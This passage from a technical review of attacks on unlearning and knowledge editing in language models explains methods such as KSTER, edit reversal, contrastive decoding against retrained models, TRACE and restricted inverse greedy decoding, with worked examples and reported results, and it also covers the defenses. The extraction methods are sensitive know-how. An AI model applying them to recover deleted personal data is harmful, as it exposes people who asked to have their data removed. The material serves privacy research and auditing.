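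The attacker doesn't need the developer's sentence because the key depends mostly on the name. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 3, the keys for one name were very similar across ten different sentences. The rephrasing attacks suggest that different wording can still change a key enough to weaken an edit, but the attacker only needs the key to be closer to the right name than to the others.

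Here is an invented example with keys of two numbers instead of thousands. Suppose the developer has edited Pellworth's key, and

$$k_* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad r_* = \begin{pmatrix}4\\-2\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $k_*^{\top}C^{-1} = (0.5,\ 1)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 2$, which gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W\,C = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

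The attacker has two candidates, Pellworth and Tom Ashdown, and gets their keys from the generic sentence. Pellworth's key differs slightly from $k_*$ because it comes from a different sentence.

| Candidate | Key | Similarity to rows of $\Delta W$ | Similarity to rows of $\Delta W\,C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pellworth | (2.1, 0.9) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Tom Ashdown | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Without the correction for $C$, the attacker would pick Ashdown. With it, Pellworth is the clear match.

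### Finding many names at once

MEMIT edits many subjects together, so its correction mixes their keys. A standard rule for inverting sums of matrices, the Woodbury identity, turns MEMIT's formula into

$$\Delta W = R\,(I + K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the edited keys and the columns of $R$ are the desired output changes. Multiplying by $C$ again removes the $C^{-1}$ at the end:

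$$\Delta W\,C = R\,(I + K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}$$

Each row is now a weighted sum of the edited keys. No single row identifies anyone, but together the rows span the same space as the keys if the keys are linearly independent and the output changes are too. In that case, the rank of $\Delta W$ also equals the number of edits, $N$.

The attacker uses a singular value decomposition to find $N$ perpendicular directions that span this space, stored as the columns of $V_N$. Each candidate key $k$ then gets the score

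$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_N^{\top}k\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the key lies inside the space and 0 if the key is perpendicular to it. The attacker keeps the $N$ candidates with the highest scores. The score separates edited names from unrelated ones well because the edited keys fill only a small part of the full space. If keys had 10,000 dimensions and pointed in random directions, an unrelated name would score about 0.1 after 100 edits.

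MEMIT changes several layers, and KSTER uses the first, where the edit has not yet altered the incoming vectors. A slightly different version of KSTER works on AlphaEdit, which restricts its correction to directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

### Finding the question

Once the attacker has a name, KSTER looks for the prompt on which the edit made the model much more certain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token. The score for a prompt is

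$$\frac{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{edited}}}{H_{\text{edited}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table shows three prompts with invented entropies.

| Prompt | Original model | Edited model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pellworth's email address is | 2.40 | 0.02 | 119 |
| Joan Pellworth works as | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Joan Pellworth lives in the United | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

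The third prompt shows why the attacker needs both models. The edited model's next-word entropy is as low there as on the first prompt, but so was the original model's. When the researchers picked the prompt with the lowest entropy in the edited model, they found the right one on the first guess for 31% to 37% of CounterFact edits, while KSTER found it for 47% to 51%. With twenty guesses, the two methods differed by at most three percentage points.

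This stage may work less well on real deletions. The experiments replaced one answer with another, so the edited model assigns a very high probability to the new answer. If the original model has memorized Pellworth's address, its entropy is already low before the edit and can't fall much further. The Max-Entropy defense would raise the entropy instead. An attacker could look for large changes in either direction, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

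The first stage doesn't have this problem, because an attacker can find the name whatever output the developer chose. Once the attacker knows that the developer deleted something about Pellworth, they could just ask the original model for her email address, phone number and identity number.

### How much the attack recovers

The researchers tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using public facts from CounterFact and zsRE. The attacker had 2,000 candidate names and 1,000 candidate prompts. After single edits with ROME, the attack ranked the right name first every time. After 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, average recall of the names was between 0.93 and 1.00.

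They also tested a weaker attacker who sees only the output scores of both models. This attacker puts every name into the generic sentence and picks the names whose next-token probabilities changed most.

The table gives the percentages recovered after 100 MEMIT edits. The last column shows the end-to-end result, in which the attacker must find the name and the question, then get the old answer from the original model.

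| Data and model | Names, from weights | Names, from output scores | Question, 1 guess | Question, 20 guesses | Old answer, 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 50 | 99 | 78 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 99 | 68 | 51 | 94 | 74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 94 | 59 | 47 | 97 | 81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 99 | 92 | 32 | 83 | 62 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 99 | 69 | 33 | 76 | 42 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 98 | 58 | 8 | 55 | 65 |

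The weaker attack nearly matches KSTER on GPT-J but does much worse on the newer models. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, it found only 43% to 55% of the names in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. It usually did better with 10 edits, probably because the effects of many edits overlap in the outputs.

With only one guess at the question, the attacker recovered 32% to 35% of the old answers on CounterFact and 7% to 28% on zsRE. The attacker doesn't always need the exact question. For Qwen2.5 on zsRE, the attack recovered more answers than questions, presumably because other wordings produced the same answer. For GPT-J on CounterFact, it found nearly all the names and questions but only 78% of the answers, perhaps because the original model couldn't answer some of the questions correctly.

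Longer lists hardly help to hide a name. The researchers added names from the film database IMDb until the list had 10 million entries, and the attack still found 93% to 97% of the 100 edited subjects. Extending the list of prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the twenty-guess recall by one or two points on CounterFact and by 3 to 11 points on zsRE. Spreading the edits over several rounds did not help either. After ten rounds of 100 edits, the attack still recovered at least 95% of the subjects from the total change in the weights.

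### Where the attack fails

Most failures come from the second stage. Sometimes the edit also affects related questions. For an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, KSTER ranked the true prompt only 17th, behind prompts such as "The headquarters of Anaal Nathrakh is in". Sun and colleagues suggest that the model treated the band as something with a location, such as a company, so the edit made it more certain about several location questions.

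A prompt that is close to the true question may be good enough for an attacker. If the true question asks for Pellworth's email address, a prompt about how to contact her could also get the model to reveal it.

In other cases, the true prompt ranks between 700th and 1,000th. The researchers call these confused edits. The edit raises the probability of the new answer, but the model becomes less certain overall, so the entropy rises. They attribute this to a conflict between the requested change and the associations that $C$ protects. The attack misses these prompts because the edit itself worked badly, so developers are unlikely to choose this as a defense.

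### Hiding the edited names among decoys

Sun and colleagues also propose a defense, subspace camouflage, which makes the correction point towards the wrong people. The developer picks real but unrelated subjects as decoys and blends their keys with the true ones:

$$\tilde K = K + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert K\rVert}{\lVert K_{\text{decoy}}\rVert}\,K_{\text{decoy}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how much the decoys contribute. The developer then replaces the correction with

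$$\Delta W_{\text{defense}} = \Delta W\,K\,(\tilde K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}\,\tilde K^{\top}C^{-1}$$

Multiplying the new correction by $K$ gives $\Delta W\,K$, so it has the same effect on the edited keys as the old one. But after the attacker multiplies the new correction by $C$, the rows of the result lie in the space spanned by the blended keys.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose Ashdown is the decoy and $\alpha = 1$. His key, scaled to the length of Pellworth's, is (1, 2), so the blended key is (3, 3). Pellworth's similarity to the rows falls to 0.93 and Ashdown's rises to 0.95, so the attacker wrongly picks Ashdown. However, the defense also increases the edit's effect on Ashdown, whose key now receives 90% of the full correction instead of 75%.

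The researchers measured protection by the average rank of the edited subjects in the attack's list of 2,000 names. A perfect attack on 100 edited subjects ranks them 1 to 100, an average of 50.5. A random order gives an average of about 1,000. The last column shows how often the edited model gives exactly the intended new answer.

| Method and data | Strength $\alpha$ | Average rank | Edits that work |
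|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 0 | 51 | 95% |
| | 5 | 394 | 96% |
| | 7 | 634 | 91% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 0 | 51 | 94% |
| | 5 | 399 | 100% |
| | 7 | 614 | 46% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 0 | 47 | 91% |
| | 3 | 162 | 88% |
| | 4 | 176 | 59% |

(The 47 on zsRE is below 50.5, presumably because some of the 100 facts share a subject.)

On CounterFact, a strength of 5 hides the names fairly well without weakening the edits, but at a strength of 7, more than half of AlphaEdit's edits fail. On zsRE, MEMIT breaks down at a strength of 4, when the average rank is still only 176. The correction has to grow to have the same effect through the blended keys, and eventually it interferes with everything else.

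The defense protects single deletions much less. With ROME at a strength of 9, the average rank of the true name rose only from 1 to 17 on CounterFact and to 30 on zsRE. If Pellworth's request was the only one, an attacker who checked a few dozen names would have a good chance of finding her.

A developer who used decoys would be protecting some people by making the model wrong about others. At a strength of 5 with MEMIT, the model's accuracy on CounterFact facts about the decoys fell from 51% to 36%, and with AlphaEdit it fell from 52% to 22%.

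### Which attackers the guarantee covers

Sun and colleagues prove that camouflage works against an attacker who studies $\Delta W$ but doesn't know $R$, the desired output changes. Such an attacker can't tell whether the developer used camouflage, because an ordinary edit with different keys and output changes could have produced the same $\Delta W$. The attacker also can't learn more about the true keys than the blend $\tilde K$ reveals. Almost any set of keys fits the same $\Delta W$ for some choice of $R$.

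The researchers argue that it would be circular to assume the attacker knows $R$, since computing it requires the deleted subjects and prompts. But their attacker already has the editing method and lists that contain those subjects and prompts. An attacker who also guessed the replacement answer, such as "dummy", could rerun the edit for each candidate and compare the results. ROME looks especially vulnerable to this, because the columns of its camouflaged correction are still multiples of $r_*$.

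A simpler option is to run every name with every prompt through both models and look for a sharp drop in entropy. Camouflage doesn't change the effect on the true prompt, so the drop should remain. With 2,000 names and 1,000 prompts, each model would process two million short inputs, which would probably take hours on one modern graphics card.

The paper tests neither approach. It does test camouflage against the weaker attack on output scores. At a strength of 5, that attack's recall on CounterFact fell from 66% to 3%, but the attack uses only the generic sentence, never the true question.

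### Undoing an edit without the original weights

An attacker who doesn't have the weights from before the edit may still be able to reverse it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a method for reversing edits using only the edited weights. They aimed to undo malicious edits, such as planted misinformation, but the same method could undo a deletion.

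They split the edited matrix $W'$ into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Because a ROME correction is rank-one and must be strong enough to override the old answer, it tends to end up in the first few pieces. In GPT2-XL, the first piece was almost parallel to the correction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the correction was spread over several pieces. To reverse an edit, the researchers dropped the first $k$ pieces and kept the rest, which requires no training or knowledge of the edited fact.

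The method was tested on 310 single edits to facts from CounterFact. With the best $k$ for each model, the next token matched the original model's in 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. An attacker wouldn't know the best $k$, but any value from 10 to 15 gave similar results.

Unlike KSTER, trimming one matrix gives evidence about the edited model itself. If the old answer returns, the edit had only suppressed it. But the reported rates overstate how many facts come back, because they compare only the first token. For the prompt "Malha, in", the original GPT-J continued with "the state of São" and the reversed model with "the north of the country", which counts as a match because both begin with "the".

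The recovered answers can also be close but wrong. The original Llama 3 output Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship, while the reversed model output the United States. An identity number that is almost right is useless. If the attack recovered each of a number's four tokens correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would recover the whole number only 41% of the time.

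Youssef and colleagues also trained models to infer the new answer from the edited matrix. This worked for 88% to more than 99% of edits made with ROME or a close variant. The method helps identify planted misinformation, but after a deletion it would probably return only the harmless replacement.

Combining the two lines of work might produce a stronger attack that reveals the edited name without the original weights. In GPT2-XL, the first piece is so close to the ROME correction that an attacker could try using it in place of $\Delta W$ in KSTER, though neither paper tests this.

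### Comparing models after retraining

The leak that KSTER exploits comes from the formulas of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A developer could avoid those formulas by retraining the model without the target. By definition, the retrained model meets the standard for removal, but *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that releasing it can still make the original model easier to exploit.

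They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B on several datasets, then started again from the same base models and left out 10% of the data. Their attacker has the weights or output scores of both versions and knows the start of each deleted passage, usually the first half. For each next token, the attack combines the probability from the original model, $p_o$, with the one from the retrained model, $p_r$:

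$$\log q = \log p_r + w\,(\log p_o - \log p_r)$$

When $w$ is above 1, this exaggerates whatever the original model learned from the deleted data. Suppose the prompt is "Joan Pellworth's identity number is", and the original model gives "the" a probability of 0.30 and "000" a probability of 0.20, so it would continue with "the". If the retrained model gives these tokens 0.30 and 0.01, then with $w = 2$ their scores are proportional to $0.30^2/0.30 = 0.3$ and $0.20^2/0.01 = 4$, so the attack picks "000". The attack ignores tokens to which the original model gives extremely low probabilities, because small differences in their probabilities would produce nonsense.

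On news articles, the original Phi-1.5 reproduced 10.1% of the deleted continuations exactly, and combining it with the retrained model raised this to 22.4%. The improvement was smaller for Llama2-7B, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The retrained models alone reproduced about 1% or less.

The most relevant test for personal data used synthetic patient records, with an attacker who might know a patient's name, date of birth or visit date. The attacker extracted 14% of the records from the original model, 21% using the original and retrained models together, and none from the retrained model alone. Retraining appeared to remove the records in this test, but having the retrained model helped the attacker extract more of them from the original.

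Wu, Pang and colleagues tested two defenses on the news data. Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, lowered the attack's success only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates lowered it to roughly that of an attack using the original model alone, but also erased most of what the model had learned from the data it was supposed to keep.

### Reconstructing deleted text with no starting point

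*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack that needs both sets of weights but no names, prompts or opening words. It targets unlearning methods that train the model to give the deleted text a lower probability. This training usually changes the input vectors of only the tokens in the training text, so comparing the two versions gives the attacker a short list of tokens.

The attack then builds sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. It keeps sequences that look fluent to the original model but surprising to the edited one, using the score

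$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{edited}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{original}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}^{\,A}}$$

PPL is perplexity, and the exponent $A$ grows as the sequence gets longer. An awkward opening can therefore score well early on if the gap between the models is large, but the text must be more fluent to score well later. The first stage of the search collects many different openings, and the second completes them.

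When eight samples at a time were deleted from Llama2-7B, the attack reconstructed 90% to 96% of them word for word, depending on the unlearning method and dataset. When 128 samples were deleted together, it still reconstructed 71% to 74%. With eight samples, ranking sequences by the original model's perplexity alone recovered only 7.5% to 37.5%. Compressing the edited weights to 4 bits made almost no difference.

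These rates are high partly because the models had strongly memorized their data, after the researchers trained each one on a small dataset for five epochs. In one test on TinyLlama with four epochs, the attack recovered 51% of the deleted samples after NPO, an approximate unlearning method, and 5% after exact retraining.

The first step wouldn't work against ROME or MEMIT, since they change only feed-forward weights and leave the input vectors unchanged. An attacker could search the whole vocabulary instead. *TRACE* tested this on TinyLlama, using only the output probabilities of both versions, and recovery after NPO fell from 51% to 27.5% with four epochs of training and from 76% to 55% with five. It did not test the search on ROME or MEMIT edits.

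### Who would have both versions

When weights are released openly, anyone who kept the original download can also get the edited version. The developer cannot recall the original copies or tell who has them.

Other people could have both versions of a private model. *TRACE* mentions engineers and auditors with access to copies kept for rollback, and participants in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model and receive successive versions of it. Customers could also query two versions of a hosted model if the provider offers both and returns token probabilities. Wu, Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker might have saved output scores before the deletion. Someone who has seen only a chatbot's written replies can't use any of these attacks as tested.

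The comparison helps an attacker most when they have no particular person in mind, because it gives them a list of people whose data the developer chose to delete. That list could be sensitive in itself, since people hiding from a stalker or an abusive relative have strong reasons to request deletion. An attacker already looking for Pellworth's number can ask the original model directly, without KSTER.

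Training the model on new data before releasing it again might hide the edits, because KSTER assumes that $\Delta W$ contains only edits, and further training would add changes in many other directions. Sun and colleagues didn't test this defense. In experiments with TRACE, fine-tuning on up to 500 other samples after unlearning made reconstruction harder but did not stop it.

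## Finding forgotten postcodes among the least likely tokens

Unlearning can make a piece of data so improbable that an attacker can identify it by its low probability. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model to forget five people's postcodes until its replies contained nothing like a postcode. They then recovered about 97% of the characters by picking the least likely letter or digit at each position.

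The tests covered fine-tuning methods, not targeted edits such as ROME. The result still matters for edits because some of them also lower the target's probability. A model that had never seen Joan Pellworth's identity number would not be expected to rank its digits below all the others.

### The invented people and the five methods

The researchers invented 400 people by pairing each of 20 first names with 20 last names. Each person has a year of birth from 1975 to 2005, one of eight blood types, a Canadian postcode such as A1N5W3, and a nine-digit social insurance number. The researchers worded a question about each item in four ways, which gave 6,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on all the pairs until the models had memorized the answers word for word.

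They then chose some people whose data the models should forget, 20 for years of birth and blood types but only 5 for postcodes and insurance numbers. They compared five methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step raises the model's error on the answers to be forgotten.
- Gradient difference does the same but also keeps training the model on other people's data.
- Gradient ascent with KL holds the model's output probabilities for other people close to the original model's.
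- Preference optimization trains the model to reply with refusals such as "I don't know".
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the answers' probability relative to the original model, and pushes less hard as it falls.

Hu and colleagues measure forgetting by the average error in the model's answers, from 0 (all correct) to 1. For a postcode, the error is the share of wrong characters, so the 97% is the share of correct characters, or about one mistake in the 30 characters of five postcodes. For a year of birth, the error is the number of years the answer is off by, divided by 20 and capped at 1.

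A higher score doesn't always mean better forgetting. A model that replies "5555555555" scores 1, but one that had never seen the data would give a plausible year. Guessing years between 1975 and 2005 at random would score about 0.49.

### Choosing the least likely character

Ordinary greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Restricted inverse greedy decoding picks the least likely one from a short list of tokens that could fit. For a postcode, it works as follows:

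1. Give the model the question and the start of the answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is".
2. Allow only letters in the first, third and fifth positions, and only digits in the others.
3. Pick the allowed token with the lowest probability.
4. Add it to the text and repeat for the next position.

In symbols, the choice at step $t$ is

$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \in \tilde V_t} p(v \mid q, v_{<t})$$

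where $q$ is the text from step 1, $v_{<t}$ is what the attack has chosen so far, and $\tilde V_t$ is the list of allowed tokens. Without the list, the attack would probably return junk, since the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens and many of them make no sense after "postcode is".

Zimmerman's postcode in the dataset is N5J2E7. Suppose the attack has found the "N" and needs the digit that follows. The table gives invented probabilities for the ten digits, as percentages of their total.

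| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After gradient ascent | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.0001 | 21 | 48 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Retrained reference | 11 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10 | 8.5 |

After gradient ascent, greedy decoding picks 7, while inverse greedy decoding picks the correct digit, 5. On the reference model, inverse greedy decoding picks 4, because the correct digit is not ranked unusually high or low.

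The correct digit ends up last because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Let $z_v$ be the score that softmax turns into the probability $p_v$. If training could change the scores directly, a step of size $\eta$ would change the score of the correct token $y$ and of any other token $v$ by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v$$

As $p_y$ approaches zero, the downward push on the correct token's score approaches its maximum, $\eta$. No other token's score falls, so the correct token's score eventually drops below all the others.

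The experiments fit this account. As Hu and colleagues continued training with gradient difference, the score rose under ordinary decoding but fell under inverse greedy decoding, so further unlearning made the data easier to recover.

### What the attack recovered

The 97% result came from gradient ascent with KL, which had scored 100% on forgetting postcodes. In the printed example, the model answered the question about Zimmerman with a string of sixes, sevens and eights, but inverse greedy decoding returned the correct postcode, N5J2E7. It also returned the correct postcode after gradient difference, and after plain gradient ascent it returned G5J2E7, with only the first letter wrong. Most evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding, as *Leak@k* (2025) points out, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed this.

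Preference optimization never pushes the correct answer down, so the researchers attacked it with restricted greedy decoding, which picks the most likely allowed token. The table shows the error before and after the attack.

| Data | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 → 0.10 | 0.85 → 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.30 |
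| Insurance number | 0.53 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.27 |

An error of 0.03 on years of birth means that the recovered years were off by an average of about seven months. (The paper describes a restriction that allows no year after 2005, but some of its sample outputs are years such as 2085, so the experiments seem to have used a looser one.)

The attack on refusals both limits the tokens and supplies the start of the answer. The second change may account for much of the effect. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) forced models trained to say "I don't know" to begin their replies with "The answer is:". This recovered much of the unlearned information without any limit on the tokens.

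Hu and colleagues assume an auditor who knows which unlearning method the developer used. An attacker who doesn't know could run both kinds of decoding and keep both results, which would use only two guesses. But the attacker needs the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which someone with the weights can compute but an ordinary chatbot user cannot see.

### Why negative preference optimization resisted better

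NPO multiplies the push of gradient ascent by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\gamma}}{1 + r^{\gamma}}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, and $\gamma$ is a setting. At the start, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.02 once the answer's probability is 1% of its original value. Training can therefore nearly stop before the answer reaches the bottom of the ranking.

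NPO scored 0.55 on years of birth under ordinary decoding, and restricted greedy decoding lowered this only slightly. Hu and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the model had not fully erased the data, but this is weak evidence because random guesses at plausible years would score about 0.49.

The researchers found better evidence with a restricted beam search on postcodes and insurance numbers. Beam search keeps the $N$ most likely partial strings at each step. They compared whichever of the final $N$ postcodes was closest to the true one with the closest of $N$ random postcodes. With about ten or more candidates, beam search came closer, and the results for insurance numbers were similar.

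This suggests that NPO left some information behind. However, the test covered only five people for each kind of data, and it compared the results with random strings instead of a beam search on the retrained reference model. That model could do slightly better than random strings if it had learned, for example, which letters were more common in the other postcodes.

NPO can still push correct answers to the bottom of the ranking. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 questions from TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, into multiple-choice questions with the correct answers reworded. After NPO, the least likely option was often the correct one, especially when its probability was extremely low. The two studies used different data, models and training settings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

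Scholten and colleagues' own method showed no such pattern. It samples several replies from the model, favors those that differ most from the original answer, and trains the model on them. Because it never trains directly against the correct answer, it does not push that answer down among the least likely tokens. Scholten and colleagues did not test whether brief retraining would bring the data back.

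### Lower precision and higher learning rates

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, usually to save memory. It can also work as an attack, because rounding the weights may undo unlearning that changed them only slightly. Earlier research had recovered unlearned general knowledge this way, so Hu and colleagues tried it on their dataset. Each cell in the table gives the error on years of birth, then on insurance numbers.

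| Method | Ordinary, 16-bit | Ordinary, 8-bit | Ordinary, 4-bit | Inverse greedy, 16-bit | Inverse greedy, 8-bit | Inverse greedy, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.44 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| Ascent with KL | 0.85 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.33 / 0.80 |
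| NPO | 0.50 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.87 |

Quantization alone recovered very little. The researchers report that the strongest attack on the first three methods combined it with inverse greedy decoding, but their figures support this only for gradient difference at 8 bits. At 4 bits, quantization mostly made inverse greedy decoding worse. After gradient ascent with KL, for example, the error on insurance numbers rose from 0.11 to 0.80. Inverse greedy decoding depends on the differences between very unlikely tokens, and rounding may blur those differences.

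Unlearning with a higher learning rate sometimes defeated inverse greedy decoding too, but in one such case, accuracy on everyone else's data fell almost to zero.

### The same attack on a model that never saw the data

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on the dataset without the data to be forgotten, as a reference. Inverse greedy decoding did not change this retrained model's error for postcodes or insurance numbers. The error fell slightly for blood types and rose slightly for years of birth, as one would expect by chance with so few people.

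Inverse greedy decoding always produced a lower error after gradient ascent, with or without the two additions, than on the reference model. These three methods therefore suppressed the data without removing it. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain recovering 97% of the characters in five random postcodes.

A single reference model is less reliable for small differences, because retraining doesn't give the same model every time. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this by retraining several small models three times each. For a typical model family, the probability of one fact in ten differed between retrained versions by more than a factor of about 2.5 (0.93 nats). In the noisiest family, that factor was about 19 (2.92 nats).

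### What an auditor can conclude without a retrained model

Yang and Yeung also studied how much an auditor can determine without a reference model. They taught made-up facts to nine models with up to 1.7 billion weights, five times each, for a total of 45 test cases. Each case had four facts to forget and four to keep. They trained a reference model for every case to check whether the results of the auditor's tests were correct.

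Their main test compares the forgotten facts with 16 similar facts that the model never learned. For each fact, the auditor computes

$$\Delta = \text{NLL}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{base}}$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. The base model is the model before it was trained on any of these facts. If $\Delta$ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the never-learned ones, the unlearned model still retains some information about the forgotten facts. The test uses wordings that were not used in training.

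The test rejected the model that still contained all the facts in all 45 cases, and accepted the reference model in 44. But it only detects facts that are too likely. To exploit this, Yang and Yeung took the model that still contained all the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answer tokens, which divides their odds by about 22,000. The test accepted this altered model in 28 cases. A larger set of tests, including a comparison with the reference model, still accepted it in 12.

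Inverse greedy decoding might catch some of the 28, because a large penalty can make an answer less likely than the alternatives. It would be less useful for the other 12, where the penalty happened to make the answers about as unlikely as they were for the reference model. Yang and Yeung expect brief retraining to expose these cases.

The number of comparison facts also limits what an auditor can conclude. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, the smallest p-value that the rank test can give is

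$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four unlearned facts and four never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is too large to reject anything after correcting for the 16 or 20 unlearned models in each case. With 16 never-learned facts, it is 1/4,845. Adding more never-learned facts takes little work because nobody has to train a model on them.

For a random string such as Pellworth's identity number, an auditor could use a simpler test. The auditor would draw 39 random nine-digit numbers, have the edited model rank them together with hers, and check whether hers comes first or last. If the model contains no information about her number, that number is equally likely to take any of the 40 places, so it would come first or last only 5% of the time. A rank in the middle would not prove that the edit removed her number.

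This doesn't work for data that people can guess. On TOFU, the retrained model gave unfamiliar answers an NLL of about 8 but gave the forgotten answers about 0.5 to 2, because their style made them fairly predictable. Yang and Yeung's test therefore rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, however well they had forgotten. Pellworth's email address, which follows from her name, would cause the same problem.

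### What to expect from targeted edits

Hu and colleagues didn't test ROME, MEMIT or neuron edits, and nobody seems to have published a test of restricted inverse greedy decoding on any of them. The closest attack is the logit lens attack of Ashuach and colleagues, which includes each layer's least likely tokens among its candidates but draws them from the whole vocabulary, not just from tokens that fit the expected format.

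The objectives Patil and colleagues describe suggest that results will vary by edit. Empty Response never targets the true answer, which may well stay ahead of the other tokens that fit. Restricted greedy decoding therefore looks like the better attack, as it was for refusals. Fact Erasure pushes the answer down. But if the editor minimizes the answer's probability $p$ itself, the push on the answer's score is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and fades as $p$ approaches zero. The answer may therefore stop falling before it reaches the bottom of the ranking, as often seems to happen with NPO.

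Switching off a privacy neuron removes its support for the target without pushing the target down. I expect the target to end up near the middle of the ranking, or still near the top if other neurons support it.

REVS is designed to move a target token to a middling rank. In the layers it edits, the intended rank is about 750 out of 128,256 tokens in Llama-3-8B and about 2,600 out of 50,400 in GPT-J. This should protect part of a surname fairly well against inverse greedy decoding, because thousands of other tokens could fit and many would rank lower.

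Keeping a postcode's digits away from the bottom of the vocabulary ranking may not protect them, because what matters is the target's rank among the tokens that fit. Suppose the model expects a two-digit token and ranks the other 99 pairs above the target. Even at rank 750 in the whole vocabulary, the target is the least likely of the 100 pairs, and inverse greedy decoding restricted to those pairs would find it immediately.

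Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, make this a design goal for models that process images. When such a model chooses between several answers, the correct one should be neither consistently first nor last, and the ranking should give an attacker nothing to exploit. If an edit always left the correct digit fifth out of ten, an attacker who knew the method could pick the fifth. For random data, the rank would therefore have to vary between targets, as it would in a model that had never seen them.

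## Probes that detect memorized text after the model stops reciting it

In a small test model, a MEMIT edit cut the probability of memorized text from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but a probe, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, could still tell memorized text from other text every time. Unlike the logit lens, a probe has to be trained on examples. Rupa and Andy (2026) conclude in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that methods judged by a model's output can leave its memory of a text in place. However, their probe has to be given the text, so it can't reveal a string that the attacker doesn't already have.

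### Why the probe must be tested on new texts

Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million weights, can recite the start of the MIT License, a standard software license, almost word for word. To test whether its hidden states reflect this memorization, an auditor could train a probe to separate the real text, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", from a paraphrase the model hasn't memorized, "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". The probe would score 100%, but it could also do so on two texts the model had never seen, because it only has to detect a word that appears in one text and not the other, such as "hereby".

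Rupa and Andy therefore test the probe on texts it wasn't trained on:

1. Collect several memorized texts, mostly licenses, and write a paraphrase of each in the same style. Check that the model doesn't reproduce the paraphrases.
2. Put 24 neutral openings before each text and record the hidden state at the last token after every layer.
3. Leave out one memorized text and its paraphrase, and train the probe on the others.
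4. Have the probe classify the pair that was left out. Repeat this for every pair and average the results.

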